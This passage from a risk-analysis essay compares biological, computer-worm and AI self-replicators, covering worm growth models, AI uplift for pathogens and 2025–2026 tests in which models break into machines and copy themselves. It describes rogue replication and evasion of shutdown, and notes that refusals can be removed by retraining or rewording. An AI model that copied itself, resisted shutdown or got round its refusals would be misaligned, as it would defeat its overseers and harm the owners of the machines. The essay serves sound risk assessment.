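All of this is a prediction about organisms that didn't exist when the group issued its warning. The biologists could study how immune systems recognise ordinary bacteria and how mirror molecules behave, but they couldn't observe a mirror bacterium in soil or in an animal. It might grow slowly because it couldn't use much of the food around it, or spread less widely than they fear. The case for not making one is still strong, since a mistake could be irreversible and nobody needs to run the experiment. The prediction shows that a biological replicator could plausibly cause an existential catastrophe, but not that ordinary or slightly modified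 pathogens could.

Intent might have little to do with such a disaster, because a scientist who made mirror bacteria for a harmless purpose could lose control of them. A group that wanted to kill everyone might also be unable to make them.

### A pandemic without malice

People may already have caused an influenza pandemic without meaning to. In 1977, a strain that had disappeared about 20 years earlier reappeared and soon spread around the world. It was genetically very close to viruses from around 1950, which would be unlikely if it had been evolving in people or animals since then, so it had probably been kept in a freezer. The two leading explanations are a laboratory accident and a vaccine trial that used live virus.

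Most people who fell ill were young, since older people had some immunity from the strain's first appearance. The pandemic was fairly mild because of this immunity, not because of anyone's good intentions, and it isn't on Cirillo and Taleb's list, which has no entries between 1974 and 2008. The same mistake with a virus that few people were immune to could have been far worse.

Several states that intended harm ran large biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, but their military planners often preferred agents that don't spread from person to person and so couldn't cause a pandemic. A commander wants a weapon to affect a chosen target at a chosen time. A contagious disease can spread to allies, neutral countries and the attacker's own population, and the attacker can't call it off. Contagion, which makes replicators so dangerous, therefore also makes them unattractive to anyone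 who hopes to win a war and live in the world afterwards.

This preference wasn't universal, and the Soviet programme also worked on contagious diseases. A government might want a contagious weapon as a last-resort threat, or might wrongly believe that it could protect its own people. But for most attackers, the wish to harm a particular enemy is a reason to avoid self-replicating weapons, so malice doesn't simply add to the danger of replication.

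The exception is an attacker who doesn't care who survives. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, wanted to wipe out all of humanity except its own few thousand members. It tried to make a weapon from anthrax, which doesn't normally spread between people, and its successful attacks used nerve agents. Few groups have had a more extreme aim, but its means were limited, so it killed far fewer people than the 1977 influenza did. An existential attack with a pathogen would require an aim like Aum's and abilities Aum never had.

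### How much AI helps

AI might supply those abilities. 80,000 Hours points to the Virology Capabilities Test, on which several AI systems did better than human virologists. The test covers practical problems in laboratory work, so the result is more worrying than a high score on textbook questions. 80,000 Hours also cites a 2023 survey in which 73% of AI researchers had substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. But the respondents were experts in AI rather than biology, and the question didn't separate how likely they thought this was from how bad it would be.

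Answering questions is also different from doing experiments. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks, some with access to AI models and the others with only the internet. Very few in either group completed the whole series, and the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but this could have been chance.

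The trial is better evidence than a written test because it measured what people managed to do. It suggests a lack of practical skill was still a serious obstacle for beginners. However, it used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best ones, and a trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might use AI for different problems.

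If AI teaches beginners to do what many biologists can already do, more people can start an outbreak, but the worst disease they can cause stays the same. That worst case could become more severe if AI helps experts design a pathogen that nobody could have made before. The fear of extinction depends mainly on this second effect, but trials with beginners can only provide evidence about the first.

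AI could also reduce the maximum harm from an engineered pandemic by speeding up the detection of new diseases and the development of vaccines. 80,000 Hours mentions AI systems that could screen synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences before a company makes them. Defenders would need to deploy these tools before attackers had theirs, and vaccines would still take time to manufacture and deliver even if AI designed them in a day.

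It also matters who controls the most capable systems. 80,000 Hours thinks large companies and governments are more likely than terrorists to have AI that can create new weapons, though it notes that terrorists might steal a model, get around its safeguards or use one that anyone can download. Most governments have a reason to avoid weapons they can't control, so there is some protection if the most capable systems stay with them. Theft or open release would weaken that protection by giving the same abilities to the few people who don't mind if a disease reaches everyone.

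## Computer worms: how far they spread and what they cost

Computer worms spread much faster than any disease. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer reached more than 90% of the machines it could infect within ten minutes. Yet worms have done far less harm than the great pandemics. The costliest so far caused roughly $10 billion in damage, and nobody has linked a worm to nearly as many deaths as even a moderate epidemic causes. Worms are a good test of the view that copying produces the worst outcomes, because they copy themselves extremely well but usually do little to the machines they infect.

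A worm looks for other machines, gets into one with a suitable weakness and starts a copy of itself there, which then does the same. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, Weaver, Paxson and colleagues classify worms by how they find targets, how they travel, what activates them, what they do besides spreading (the payload), and who might release them. The first three features determine how far and how fast a worm spreads, while the payload mostly determines what happens to infected machines.

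Some early worms did useful work. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, mentions five that John Shoch and Jon Hupp wrote at Xerox in 1982 for jobs such as posting announcements. Researchers abandoned useful worms after they realised how serious a malfunction could be.

### Code Red and the growth curve

Copying produces exponential growth only if the new copies can find new hosts, as the Code Red worm showed in 2001. Code Red attacked web servers running Microsoft's IIS software, for which Microsoft had released a patch on 26 June, 16 days before the first version of the worm appeared. That version spread slowly because every copy tried the same addresses in the same order, so new copies mostly contacted machines that earlier ones had already tried. On 19 July a version without this mistake appeared and infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours.

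Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, explained the second version's growth with a simple model. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines that already have the worm, and K the number of machines that each copy infects per hour at the start. Copies pick addresses at random, so only a share 1 − *a* of the vulnerable machines they find are new. The share *a* therefore grows at a rate of

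K × *a* × (1 − *a*)

While *a* is small, the last factor is close to 1 and growth is exponential. As *a* approaches 1, the worm runs out of new machines. Solving the equation gives an S-shaped logistic curve:

infected machines = C / (1 + exp(−K × (*t* − T)))

Here C is the ceiling, *t* is the time in hours, and T is when half the vulnerable machines have the worm. Moore and colleagues compared their measurements with this curve, using C = 360,000, K = 1.6 and T = 16 (16:00 UTC). With those values, the curve gives the following numbers for 19 July.

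| Time (UTC) | Infected machines in the model |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | 600 |
| 13:00 | 2,900 |
| 14:00 | 14,000 |
| 15:00 | 60,000 |
| 16:00 | 180,000 |
| 17:00 | 300,000 |
| 18:00 | 346,000 |

The number of infected machines grows almost fivefold in each of the first few hours, but by only 15% in the last. In the model, growth is fastest at the halfway point, where it reaches K × C / 4, or 2,400 machines a minute. The measured rate peaked at more than 2,000 a minute, although data are missing for part of the peak.

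The fit is less exact for the early doubling time. A K of 1.6 implies doubling every 26 minutes, and the K of 1.8 that Staniford and colleagues got from another network's data implies 23 minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives 37 minutes for the same outbreak.

The logistic curve has a different ceiling from the final-size equation for epidemics because people recover or die, while an infected machine keeps spreading a worm until somebody cleans it, disconnects it or switches it off. If each copy infects 1.6 machines an hour and runs for ten hours, its reproduction number (R) is 16. Under the final-size equation, all but about one in nine million vulnerable machines would then catch the worm. To get R below 1, owners would have had to clean their machines within 38 minutes of infection on average.

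A fast worm should therefore reach nearly every machine it can infect, but these machines may still be a small part of the network. Code Red infected 359,000 machines, about 0.3% of the roughly 125 million computers then on the Internet. The Morris worm of 1988 infected far fewer machines but a much larger share of the network, at least one in 20 by Orman's estimate. A contributor to *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, a discussion among network operators, put the share at one in ten.

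Even a careful count of infected machines can be badly wrong. In the first half of August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw Code Red coming from two million Internet addresses, but from no more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period. Many Internet providers gave a computer a new address each time it connected, so one infected machine could be counted a dozen times.

### Faster worms and larger ones

Slammer attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software. It infected at least 75,000 machines, far fewer than Code Red, but spread much faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of copies doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. At that rate, going from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes. In practice the worm slowed down after about three minutes, before it ran out of machines to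 infect, because its copies were competing for bandwidth and parts of the network couldn't carry any more traffic.

Owners would have had to clean their machines within about ten seconds to stop Slammer. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which was quick for a human response. This relieved the network congestion but did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached almost every vulnerable machine.

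Speed also makes rarer software a practical target. A worm as fast as Slammer could infect about 20,000 vulnerable machines in under an hour. Security researchers had thought that a worm could not easily find vulnerable machines if there were fewer than about that many on the Internet.

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, spread more slowly than either but eventually infected more devices. It targeted cheap connected devices such as cameras and home routers, many of which still had their factory passwords, and its creators used them as a botnet to flood websites with traffic. In 2017, Manos Antonakakis and colleagues estimated that the number of infected devices initially doubled about every 75 minutes and reached nearly 65,000 in the first 20 hours. It then stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 for some time, and peaked at about 600,000 in November after new versions began infecting other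 kinds of device.

| Worm | Early doubling time | Machines infected | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | 23 to 37 minutes | 359,000 | Under 14 hours |
| Slammer, January 2003 | 8.5 seconds | At least 75,000 | Over 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes |
| Mirai, from August 2016 | About 75 minutes | About 600,000 at its peak | Almost four months |

These three worms suggest that how fast a worm spreads is a poor guide to how many machines it infects. Slammer doubled more than 100 times as fast as Code Red but infected about a fifth as many machines. Mirai's later growth came from new versions that people wrote to infect more machines.

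In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public library from which JavaScript programmers download packages of code. It stole the login details of people who maintained these packages and used them to publish infected versions, which could then steal from other programmers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency counted more than 500 infected packages. A second version in November published stolen secrets in more than 25,000 online code repositories. It was also programmed to delete the user's files if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen, so blocking it could make the damage worse.

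Shai-Hulud copied itself through npm, a central point of distribution. One infected package could spread to every program that used it, which gave the worm far more reach than Code Red got by trying random addresses. But npm's operators could also remove an infected version for everyone at once, which nobody could do for the machines infected with Code Red.

### Four worms and what their authors wanted

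Morris apparently meant no damage, and his worm had no destructive payload. But within about six and a half hours of its release, the worm was using up the resources of Sun and VAX computers across the country and bringing them to a halt, according to Moore, Shannon and Brown. By then, Andy Sudduth of Harvard was warning other users that there might be a virus loose on the Internet. Slammer also had no malicious payload, but its traffic led to cancelled flights and cash-machine failures, and disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

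Stuxnet was built to do harm, and it spread widely, but it did little damage to nearly all the computers it infected. Most experts attribute the worm, which came to light in 2010, to the United States and Israel. It infected about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, but its payload was designed to do physical damage only where it found the particular equipment that controlled Iran's uranium centrifuges. It may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

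WannaCry encrypted the files on more than 200,000 computers in May 2017 and demanded money to restore them. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address to study the worm and found that copies of it stopped when they got a response from the address. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, call this an accidental kill switch. It halted the attack after seven hours, and they estimate the damage at about $1 billion. The attackers wanted to infect as many machines as they could, but an oversight in their code kept the total down.

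NotPetya followed in June. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military, put it into an update for a Ukrainian accounting program. It then spread through the networks of international companies with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. Halstead and Righetti put the total damage at about $10 billion, much of it outside Ukraine, although they write that NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to that country.

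The four cases support the replication view's claim that a release can go much further than its author wants. Judging by intent alone, we would have expected the Morris worm to be harmless and NotPetya to affect only Ukraine. But intent still matters, because it shapes the payload. WannaCry and NotPetya spread using some of the same attack tools, which America's National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April 2017. NotPetya did about ten times as much damage, partly because it was built to destroy data and partly because nobody found a switch to turn it off.

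### What sets the ceiling

A worm can infect only machines that share a weakness, so a network with many different kinds of software limits how far it can spread, just as planting several crops in a field limits the spread of a plant disease. But common software is cheaper to maintain and makes it easier to exchange files, so people have good reason to use it.

Patching reduces the number of machines a worm can infect and slows its spread. Code Red's author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight on 19 July, but it survived on machines with inaccurate clocks and began spreading again on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues found that its growth rate, K, had fallen from 1.8 to about 0.7. The worm still searched at random and at the same speed, so the drop suggests that only about 39% as many machines were vulnerable and each copy took longer to find one.

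Other measurements of the same outbreak suggest that patching had less effect. Moore and colleagues tested a random sample of the original victims every day and found that only 32% had patched their machines before 1 August. The worm also spread from 275,000 addresses that day, three quarters of July's total, though address counts can overstate the number of infected machines. The sample is probably the most direct evidence, and it suggests that most owners ignored nearly two weeks of heavy news coverage and acted only when the worm returned. The patched share then rose to 64%.

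Patching rates also varied widely between countries. By 14 August, 66% of the original victims in the United Kingdom had patched their machines, compared with 13% in China. A worm that survives in a few poorly maintained places can keep attacking machines elsewhere, much as a disease that persists in animals can keep reinfecting people.

Halstead and Righetti report that between 1998 and 2005 individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has made this much harder, and states have carried out the major recent attacks. The main obstacle now is finding what Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit", a way to take control of widely used software without the user doing anything. They judge this much harder than the rest of the work of building a destructive worm.

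AI could remove that obstacle. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti surveyed experts and forecasters about a scenario in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such an exploit within three months. In that scenario, the median estimated chance of at least one $10 billion worm in 2026 roughly tripled. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so the result is rough at best. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but Halstead and Righetti think both dates now look too late because models became much better at developing exploits in 2026.

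More attackers would mean more worms, but wouldn't increase the most damage each one could do unless a worm could use several unknown flaws at once. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws first, and Halstead and Righetti treat the balance between attack and defence as an open question.

### What the worst worm might cost

In 2004, Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson of the International Computer Science Institute tried to estimate the damage from the worst plausible worm attack on the United States. They imagined a worm that targeted services in common versions of Windows. Bekker (2004) called their calculation crude in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*. The headline figure of $50 billion was about 0.4% of America's annual output at the time. A contributor to *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a discussion on a network operators' mailing list, gave the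 full range as $52 billion to $103 billion.

The same message gave a reason to doubt that such figures mean much. Some people rebuilt their Windows computers several times a year anyway, so one more rebuild after a worm might add little to their costs. The message also listed estimates by a firm called mi2g, which put the damage from the Sobig worm at $37.1 billion and from MyDoom at $22.6 billion. These estimates were probably far too high. They would mean that Sobig, an ordinary worm of 2003, cost more than two thirds of Weaver and Paxson's lower figure, and the message described mi2g as not necessarily well respected.

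More recent estimates also differ, but by less. Halstead and Righetti's figures for WannaCry and NotPetya total about $11 billion, while Dubber and Lazar (2025) give more than $14 billion in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions of the two worms could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

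That would be an enormous loss for the companies involved, but it is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, the damage would be closer to a mild recession than to a threat to civilisation. However, these calculations mostly count repairs, lost data and lost working time. Money would not be a good measure of the harm if a worm shut down a country's electricity or water for months.

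### From disabled machines to deaths

A worm can kill people only if it disables something they need to stay alive, the backups fail, and the outage lasts longer than they can cope with. Most infected machines aren't needed to keep anyone alive. When a company's office computers stop working, it may lose a great deal of money, but its employees are physically unharmed.

WannaCry forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. A later analysis found no detectable increase in deaths, probably because staff moved patients elsewhere, used paper records and treated the most urgent cases first. But American researchers have estimated that ransomware attacks on hospitals between 2016 and 2021 killed between 42 and 67 elderly patients covered by Medicare. These were mostly separate attacks by criminals rather than the work of one worm, and the number of deaths is small compared with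 even a minor epidemic.

Electricity is a more worrying target because hospitals, water pumps, food storage and communications all depend on it. In December 2015, hackers took control of grid computers in Ukraine and cut the power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand. The outage would have been much worse in a country whose substations could only be run by computer.

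R is even less useful for estimating deaths from a worm than deaths from a disease, because a worm spreads through machines, and the harm to people depends on what those machines control. A disease damages the host it copies itself in, so every additional infection carries some chance of death.

### Whether cyber harm alone could be existential

80,000 Hours thinks AI-enabled cyberwarfare is unlikely to pose an existential threat by itself, since even the most damaging attacks wouldn't come close to causing extinction. It thinks a cyberattack, such as a worm, could more plausibly pose one indirectly, for example by triggering the launch of nuclear weapons or giving a malicious group the information it needs to make a biological weapon.

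This view fits the record, but 80,000 Hours states it in a few sentences and doesn't analyse a long failure of infrastructure. Dubber and Lazar argue that this possibility should be taken seriously. They focus on military AI cyber agents, which plan and carry out attacks without human direction. They argue that states will design these agents to threaten electricity, fuel and water, because the threat of civilian deaths puts powerful pressure on an enemy. Smaller states might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an attack destroys their government. Competition would then push states to deploy such agents before testing them properly.

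Copying is central to Dubber and Lazar's argument. A robot weapon that escapes human control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but a software agent can install copies of itself in many countries and replace those that defenders remove. Defenders could never be certain they had found every copy. Dubber and Lazar think that eliminating such an agent might require rebuilding parts of the world's telecommunications.

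They consider three objections:

- **The agent would be too fragile.** AI models often fail in unfamiliar situations, and an enemy could deliberately confuse them. Dubber and Lazar reply that network traffic follows fixed rules, which makes it easier for a machine to interpret than a battlefield, and that WannaCry and NotPetya did great damage with no ability to adapt.
- **Defenders would notice it.** AI models are large files, and copying them creates a lot of traffic. The reply is that attackers have stolen hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations without anyone noticing in time, and that an agent could install its full model on only a few machines.
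- **States could ban such weapons.** Dubber and Lazar doubt that anyone could verify a ban, and software leaks more easily than nuclear material.

The reply about fragility is the least convincing. The two worms show that simple code can do a lot of damage in a few hours, before anyone understands it, but not that an agent could keep doing damage for months while engineers studied it and changed their systems, as a lasting infrastructure failure would require. Dubber and Lazar also acknowledged in 2025 that choosing and carrying out the final attack without human help was the weakest part of existing systems, and that running a model across many scattered machines would make it slower and less reliable.

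Dubber and Lazar disagree with 80,000 Hours less than it first appears, because they claim only that the risk is catastrophic. The definition they use covers enormous losses in general and places the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, near its lower end. An attack could meet that definition and still leave more than 99.99% of humanity alive.

The harm would become existential only if essential services stayed down in most of the world for longer than people could survive without them, and people couldn't find substitutes. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing networks into separate sections, keeping manual controls and storing important records offline. Each of these measures makes such a failure harder to cause. An agent also couldn't cut off electricity everywhere without shutting down most of the computers it ran on.

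An agent might still do lasting harm without causing a collapse. If copies in thousands of power stations and water plants could survive every attempt to remove them, whoever controlled the copies could threaten to cut off power and water whenever a government disobeyed. Perhaps few people would die, but governments could lose much of their freedom to act. A conventional worm can't coerce a government by itself, because somebody has to decide what to demand and when to carry out the threat.

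## AI systems that copy themselves: what the tests show

Unlike a conventional worm, an AI replicator might make threats of its own. By late 2026, researchers had good evidence that AI systems can copy themselves onto poorly protected test machines. They knew much less about whether the copies could keep multiplying on the real Internet, or whether an AI system would start copying itself without being told to.

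### Capability and propensity

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's capability to self-replicate (whether it succeeds if it tries) from its propensity (whether it tries). Rogue replication usually needs both, but an AI worm needs only the capability, because the person who launches it supplies the motive.

According to Air and colleagues, METR made rogue replication a separate category of threat in 2024. The category covers agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such an agent would need the abilities that RepliBench tests, starting with obtaining its own weights. It could hijack computers or rent them with money it had earned or stolen.

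A person who launches an AI worm can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, instead of stealing weights. A rogue commercial model might also need much more hardware than an ordinary server has. Air and colleagues therefore see more barriers to rogue replication than to AI worms, which is a reason to give rogue replication lower priority for now. They expect the barriers to weaken because small open-weight models are improving quickly and because a capable system could train a smaller model to imitate it or install a different one.

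Some agents could copy themselves without copying any weights. *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source program that sends requests to a model running elsewhere. Copying the text files is enough to copy the agent. These agents could be as hard to get rid of as computer viruses, and competition between them could make the problem escalate quickly, but the essay doesn't consider them a likely existential threat. They depend on somebody else's model, so whoever runs it could refuse their requests.

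### Tests up to 2025

Early tests gave the model access to the target machine in advance. In one such experiment, cited by Air and colleagues, an agent based on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of attempts. This showed that a freely available model could copy itself, but not that it could break into a machine.

RepliBench (2025) split self-replication into 86 smaller tasks. According to AISI's summary, the five leading models in the study succeeded at many of them and were improving rapidly, but didn't yet pose a credible threat. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

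Success on separate tasks can make a model look closer to self-replication than it is. If replication took eight steps and a model had a 90% chance of completing each, it would complete all eight only 43% of the time. Counting a task as passed after one success in ten tries is also generous when an early mistake can ruin all the later steps.

Air and colleagues report that AISI's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, so they gave no sign that the models intended to use this ability.

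### Breaking in and copying

The Palisade experiment of May 2026 tested breaking in and copying together. An agent on one machine had to take over a second machine, where the researchers had planted one easy weakness, and get a working AI model running there. The researchers gave the agent a prompt with its goal and the target's address, then no further help. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

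| Model | What it installed | Success rate, without refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

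The rates for the two Qwen models are better evidence of whether a chain of copies could continue than the more striking 81% for Opus 4.6, because the next generation would have had only Qwen's abilities.

The two right-hand columns differ because models often refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 56% of its runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 62%. The rates that exclude refusals are better for judging the risk from AI worms, since an attacker can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, and rewording the task sometimes stopped the refusals too. Refusals are still a barrier for an unmodified model that nobody is trying to manipulate.

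Breaking in was usually easier than copying. Opus 4 took full control of the target in every run but got a copy running in only 6%, so nearly all of the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 came from better copying and installation. Qwen3.5-122B took control in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse and got a copy running in 19%. Many of the failures after the break-in happened because the agent ran out of working memory or a file transfer took too long, and Air and colleagues think better software around the model could help.

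The researchers also tested whether a copy could copy itself again. They saved the state of a machine that an agent had taken over, started the copy on that machine and gave the copy a new target with a different weakness. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at this second step and 6% at the third. If each copy had only one attempt, a chain would complete all three steps about once in 1,000 tries, so an agent with these success rates would need many attempts per copy.

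In the four-country run mentioned earlier, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. The model spread through the United States and Finland to India in 2 hours and 41 minutes before they stopped the experiment. This chain shows that self-replication over several generations is possible, but a single run isn't enough to estimate how often a chain would get that far.

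The targets were much easier to break into than most real machines. They lacked the firewalls and monitoring that a company would normally have, and their login details were stored in places where real applications rarely keep them. They also had graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that AI models usually run on, that were powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs. They didn't test this step.

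Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quoted outside experts who thought the headlines had exaggerated the results. One of them, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, called the system "a worm with a planner attached". That seems fair but not very reassuring, because an ordinary worm can't plan.

### How many targets each copy needs

We can use these success rates to estimate when copies would start to multiply. Suppose each copy tries *m* suitable targets and has a probability *p* of installing a working copy on each. Then

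R = *m* × *p*

and R is above 1 when *m* is greater than 1/*p*. With *p* = 0.06, the third-step rate for Qwen3.5-122B, this means 17 targets. With *p* = 0.33, the rate for Qwen3.6-27B, it means just over 3.

These numbers are uncertain because the samples are small. In separate runs where each copy had to launch the next one itself, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 attempts, also 6%. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 2% to 20%, so the number of targets needed could be anywhere from 5 to nearly 60.

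The calculation also relies on several assumptions:

- Every attempt has the same chance of success, and one failure doesn't make the next more likely. In practice, a copy with a faulty installation might fail every time.
- Copies don't waste attempts on machines that other copies have already taken. This is reasonable at the start but not near the ceiling.
- Each copy lasts long enough to try all its targets.
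- The copies don't refuse. If we count refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 6 of 421 runs at the third step and would need 71 targets.
- Real targets are as weak as the planted ones.

Time is probably not the main limit on replication. Air and colleagues say that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts would take 8.5 to 17 hours. They cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, enough time for at least 240 attempts. A replicator as conspicuous as this one might be caught much sooner, but defenders would still have to act within hours.

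The supply of targets is a bigger problem for the replicator. If one in 100,000 machines on the Internet were suitable (an invented figure), a copy with a 6% success rate would have to search about 1.7 million machines to find the 17 it needs for one success on average. A copy with a 33% success rate would have to search about 300,000. An ordinary scanning program could do the searching, but defenders might notice so much scanning.

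Even with 17 targets, an outbreak would be unlikely. At a 6% success rate, a copy fails on all 17 about 35% of the time, and because R is barely above 1, most of the remaining chains would eventually die out too.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that doesn't need a GPU on every machine it infects. It installs its open-weight model on machines with a suitable GPU. On weaker machines, it installs only the surrounding software, which sends prompts to an infected machine that can run the model. The weaker machines extend the worm's reach, but they become useless to it if defenders cut them off from every copy of the model.

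Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, which included servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They gave each machine weaknesses common in company networks. Each run lasted seven days without human help. On average, the worm gained high-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest line of descent in each run averaged 5.1 generations, and the longest in any run was seven.

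These results show more clearly than Palisade's that R can be above 1. If R had been 1 or less, many of the runs would have ended after one or two copies, because chance extinctions are common near the threshold. Instead, the number of machines reached varied by only about three from run to run. But these runs took place in a small network full of weak machines, and R would be lower wherever suitable targets were harder to find.

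The worm spread slowly. It went from one infected machine to about 21 in a week, an average doubling time of about 38 hours, compared with 75 minutes for Mirai in its early growth. The first few doublings may have been faster, since the worm was running out of targets by the end.

In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) put the success rate for a full attack at about 37%. Clark, who works at Anthropic, considered this high enough to be concerning but low enough for the test to remain useful for measuring future models. At that rate, a copy would need just under three suitable targets, on average, to produce one new copy (R = 1).

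The most important difference from older worms, which exploit a fixed list of weaknesses, is that this one examined each machine and worked out an attack for it. It also read published security warnings and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public after its model's training had ended. Releasing a patch can therefore help an AI worm if the release draws attention to a weakness that many owners are slow to fix.

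Suppose there are 20 weaknesses, each present on 2% of machines, independently of the others. A worm that can use only one of them can infect at most 2% of machines, while a worm that can use any of them can infect up to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Fixing the weakness the first worm uses on every machine would stop that worm completely, but would lower the second worm's maximum only to about 32%.

The researchers deliberately didn't try to make the worm hard to detect, so a criminal version might do better against defenders. But they also chose the weaknesses and put them close together, which may have made it easier for the worm to spread. They have withheld parts of the method and the code to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but means most outside researchers can't yet check the result. The paper was still under peer review when they released it.

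### Copies on household devices

Anthropic's report of 12 October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, examined whether a self-replicating AI needs powerful computers. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, an article in Czech, lists the five steps that Anthropic studied: finding a target, getting permission to run programs on it, transferring the model, getting it running, and repeating the process from there.

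Anthropic tested parts of this sequence separately. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also split a somewhat larger model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, which together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, writing 1,000 tokens, or a page or two of text, takes 43 minutes.

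The full sequence needed a far bigger model. The researchers set up eight simulated Android devices with some security measures removed and started an agent based on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. It spread across all eight devices in four of five trials and reached seven in the other. GLM-5.2 was too large to run on the devices, so it installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each. GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server throughout, and switching off that server would have stopped the spread.

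Under a strict definition, this wasn't self-replication, because the model that could organise the spread was too large for the devices and the smaller models that fit on cheap devices lacked that ability. Anthropic expects smaller models to catch up soon. Based on past improvements in general ability, it projected that a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer could reach the necessary level by the end of 2026.

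This projection may be right about general ability but wrong about when a working replicator will appear. GLM-5.2 succeeded on simulated devices without normal security, so a small model that matched it would still have to cope with real devices, defenders, and its own slow speed on those devices. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) also notes that the experiments didn't demonstrate autonomous replication through commercial data centres.

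Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes Anthropic's prediction that such a replicator would have "a doubling time of days". This fits the estimated time to set up a model using only the TV boxes' computing power, which was 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma.

Anthropic also estimated what a very large population could do, based on Kimwolf, a botnet that had infected more than two million devices at its peak. If every 15 devices shared one copy of Gemma, a botnet that size could run about 133,000 copies. Their combined computing power would equal roughly 40 H100s, a type of data-centre GPU. At the rental prices Air and colleagues give, 40 H100s would cost about $100 to $160 an hour.

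Tom's Hardware therefore found the estimate unimpressive, and added that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agents' work. That figure is misleading because the copies would share the work. Going from one copy of Gemma to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings, which at 71 to 150 hours each would take 7 to 15 weeks if every attempt worked and targets didn't run short. Both assumptions are very optimistic for the replicator, but the calculation shows that slow copying alone wouldn't protect us for long.

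Outside experts disagreed about the report. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* quoted Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who saw a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in it. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because there might be no single place to shut down a worm that improvised its attacks and ran on many devices. Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, called the threat less new than it seems.

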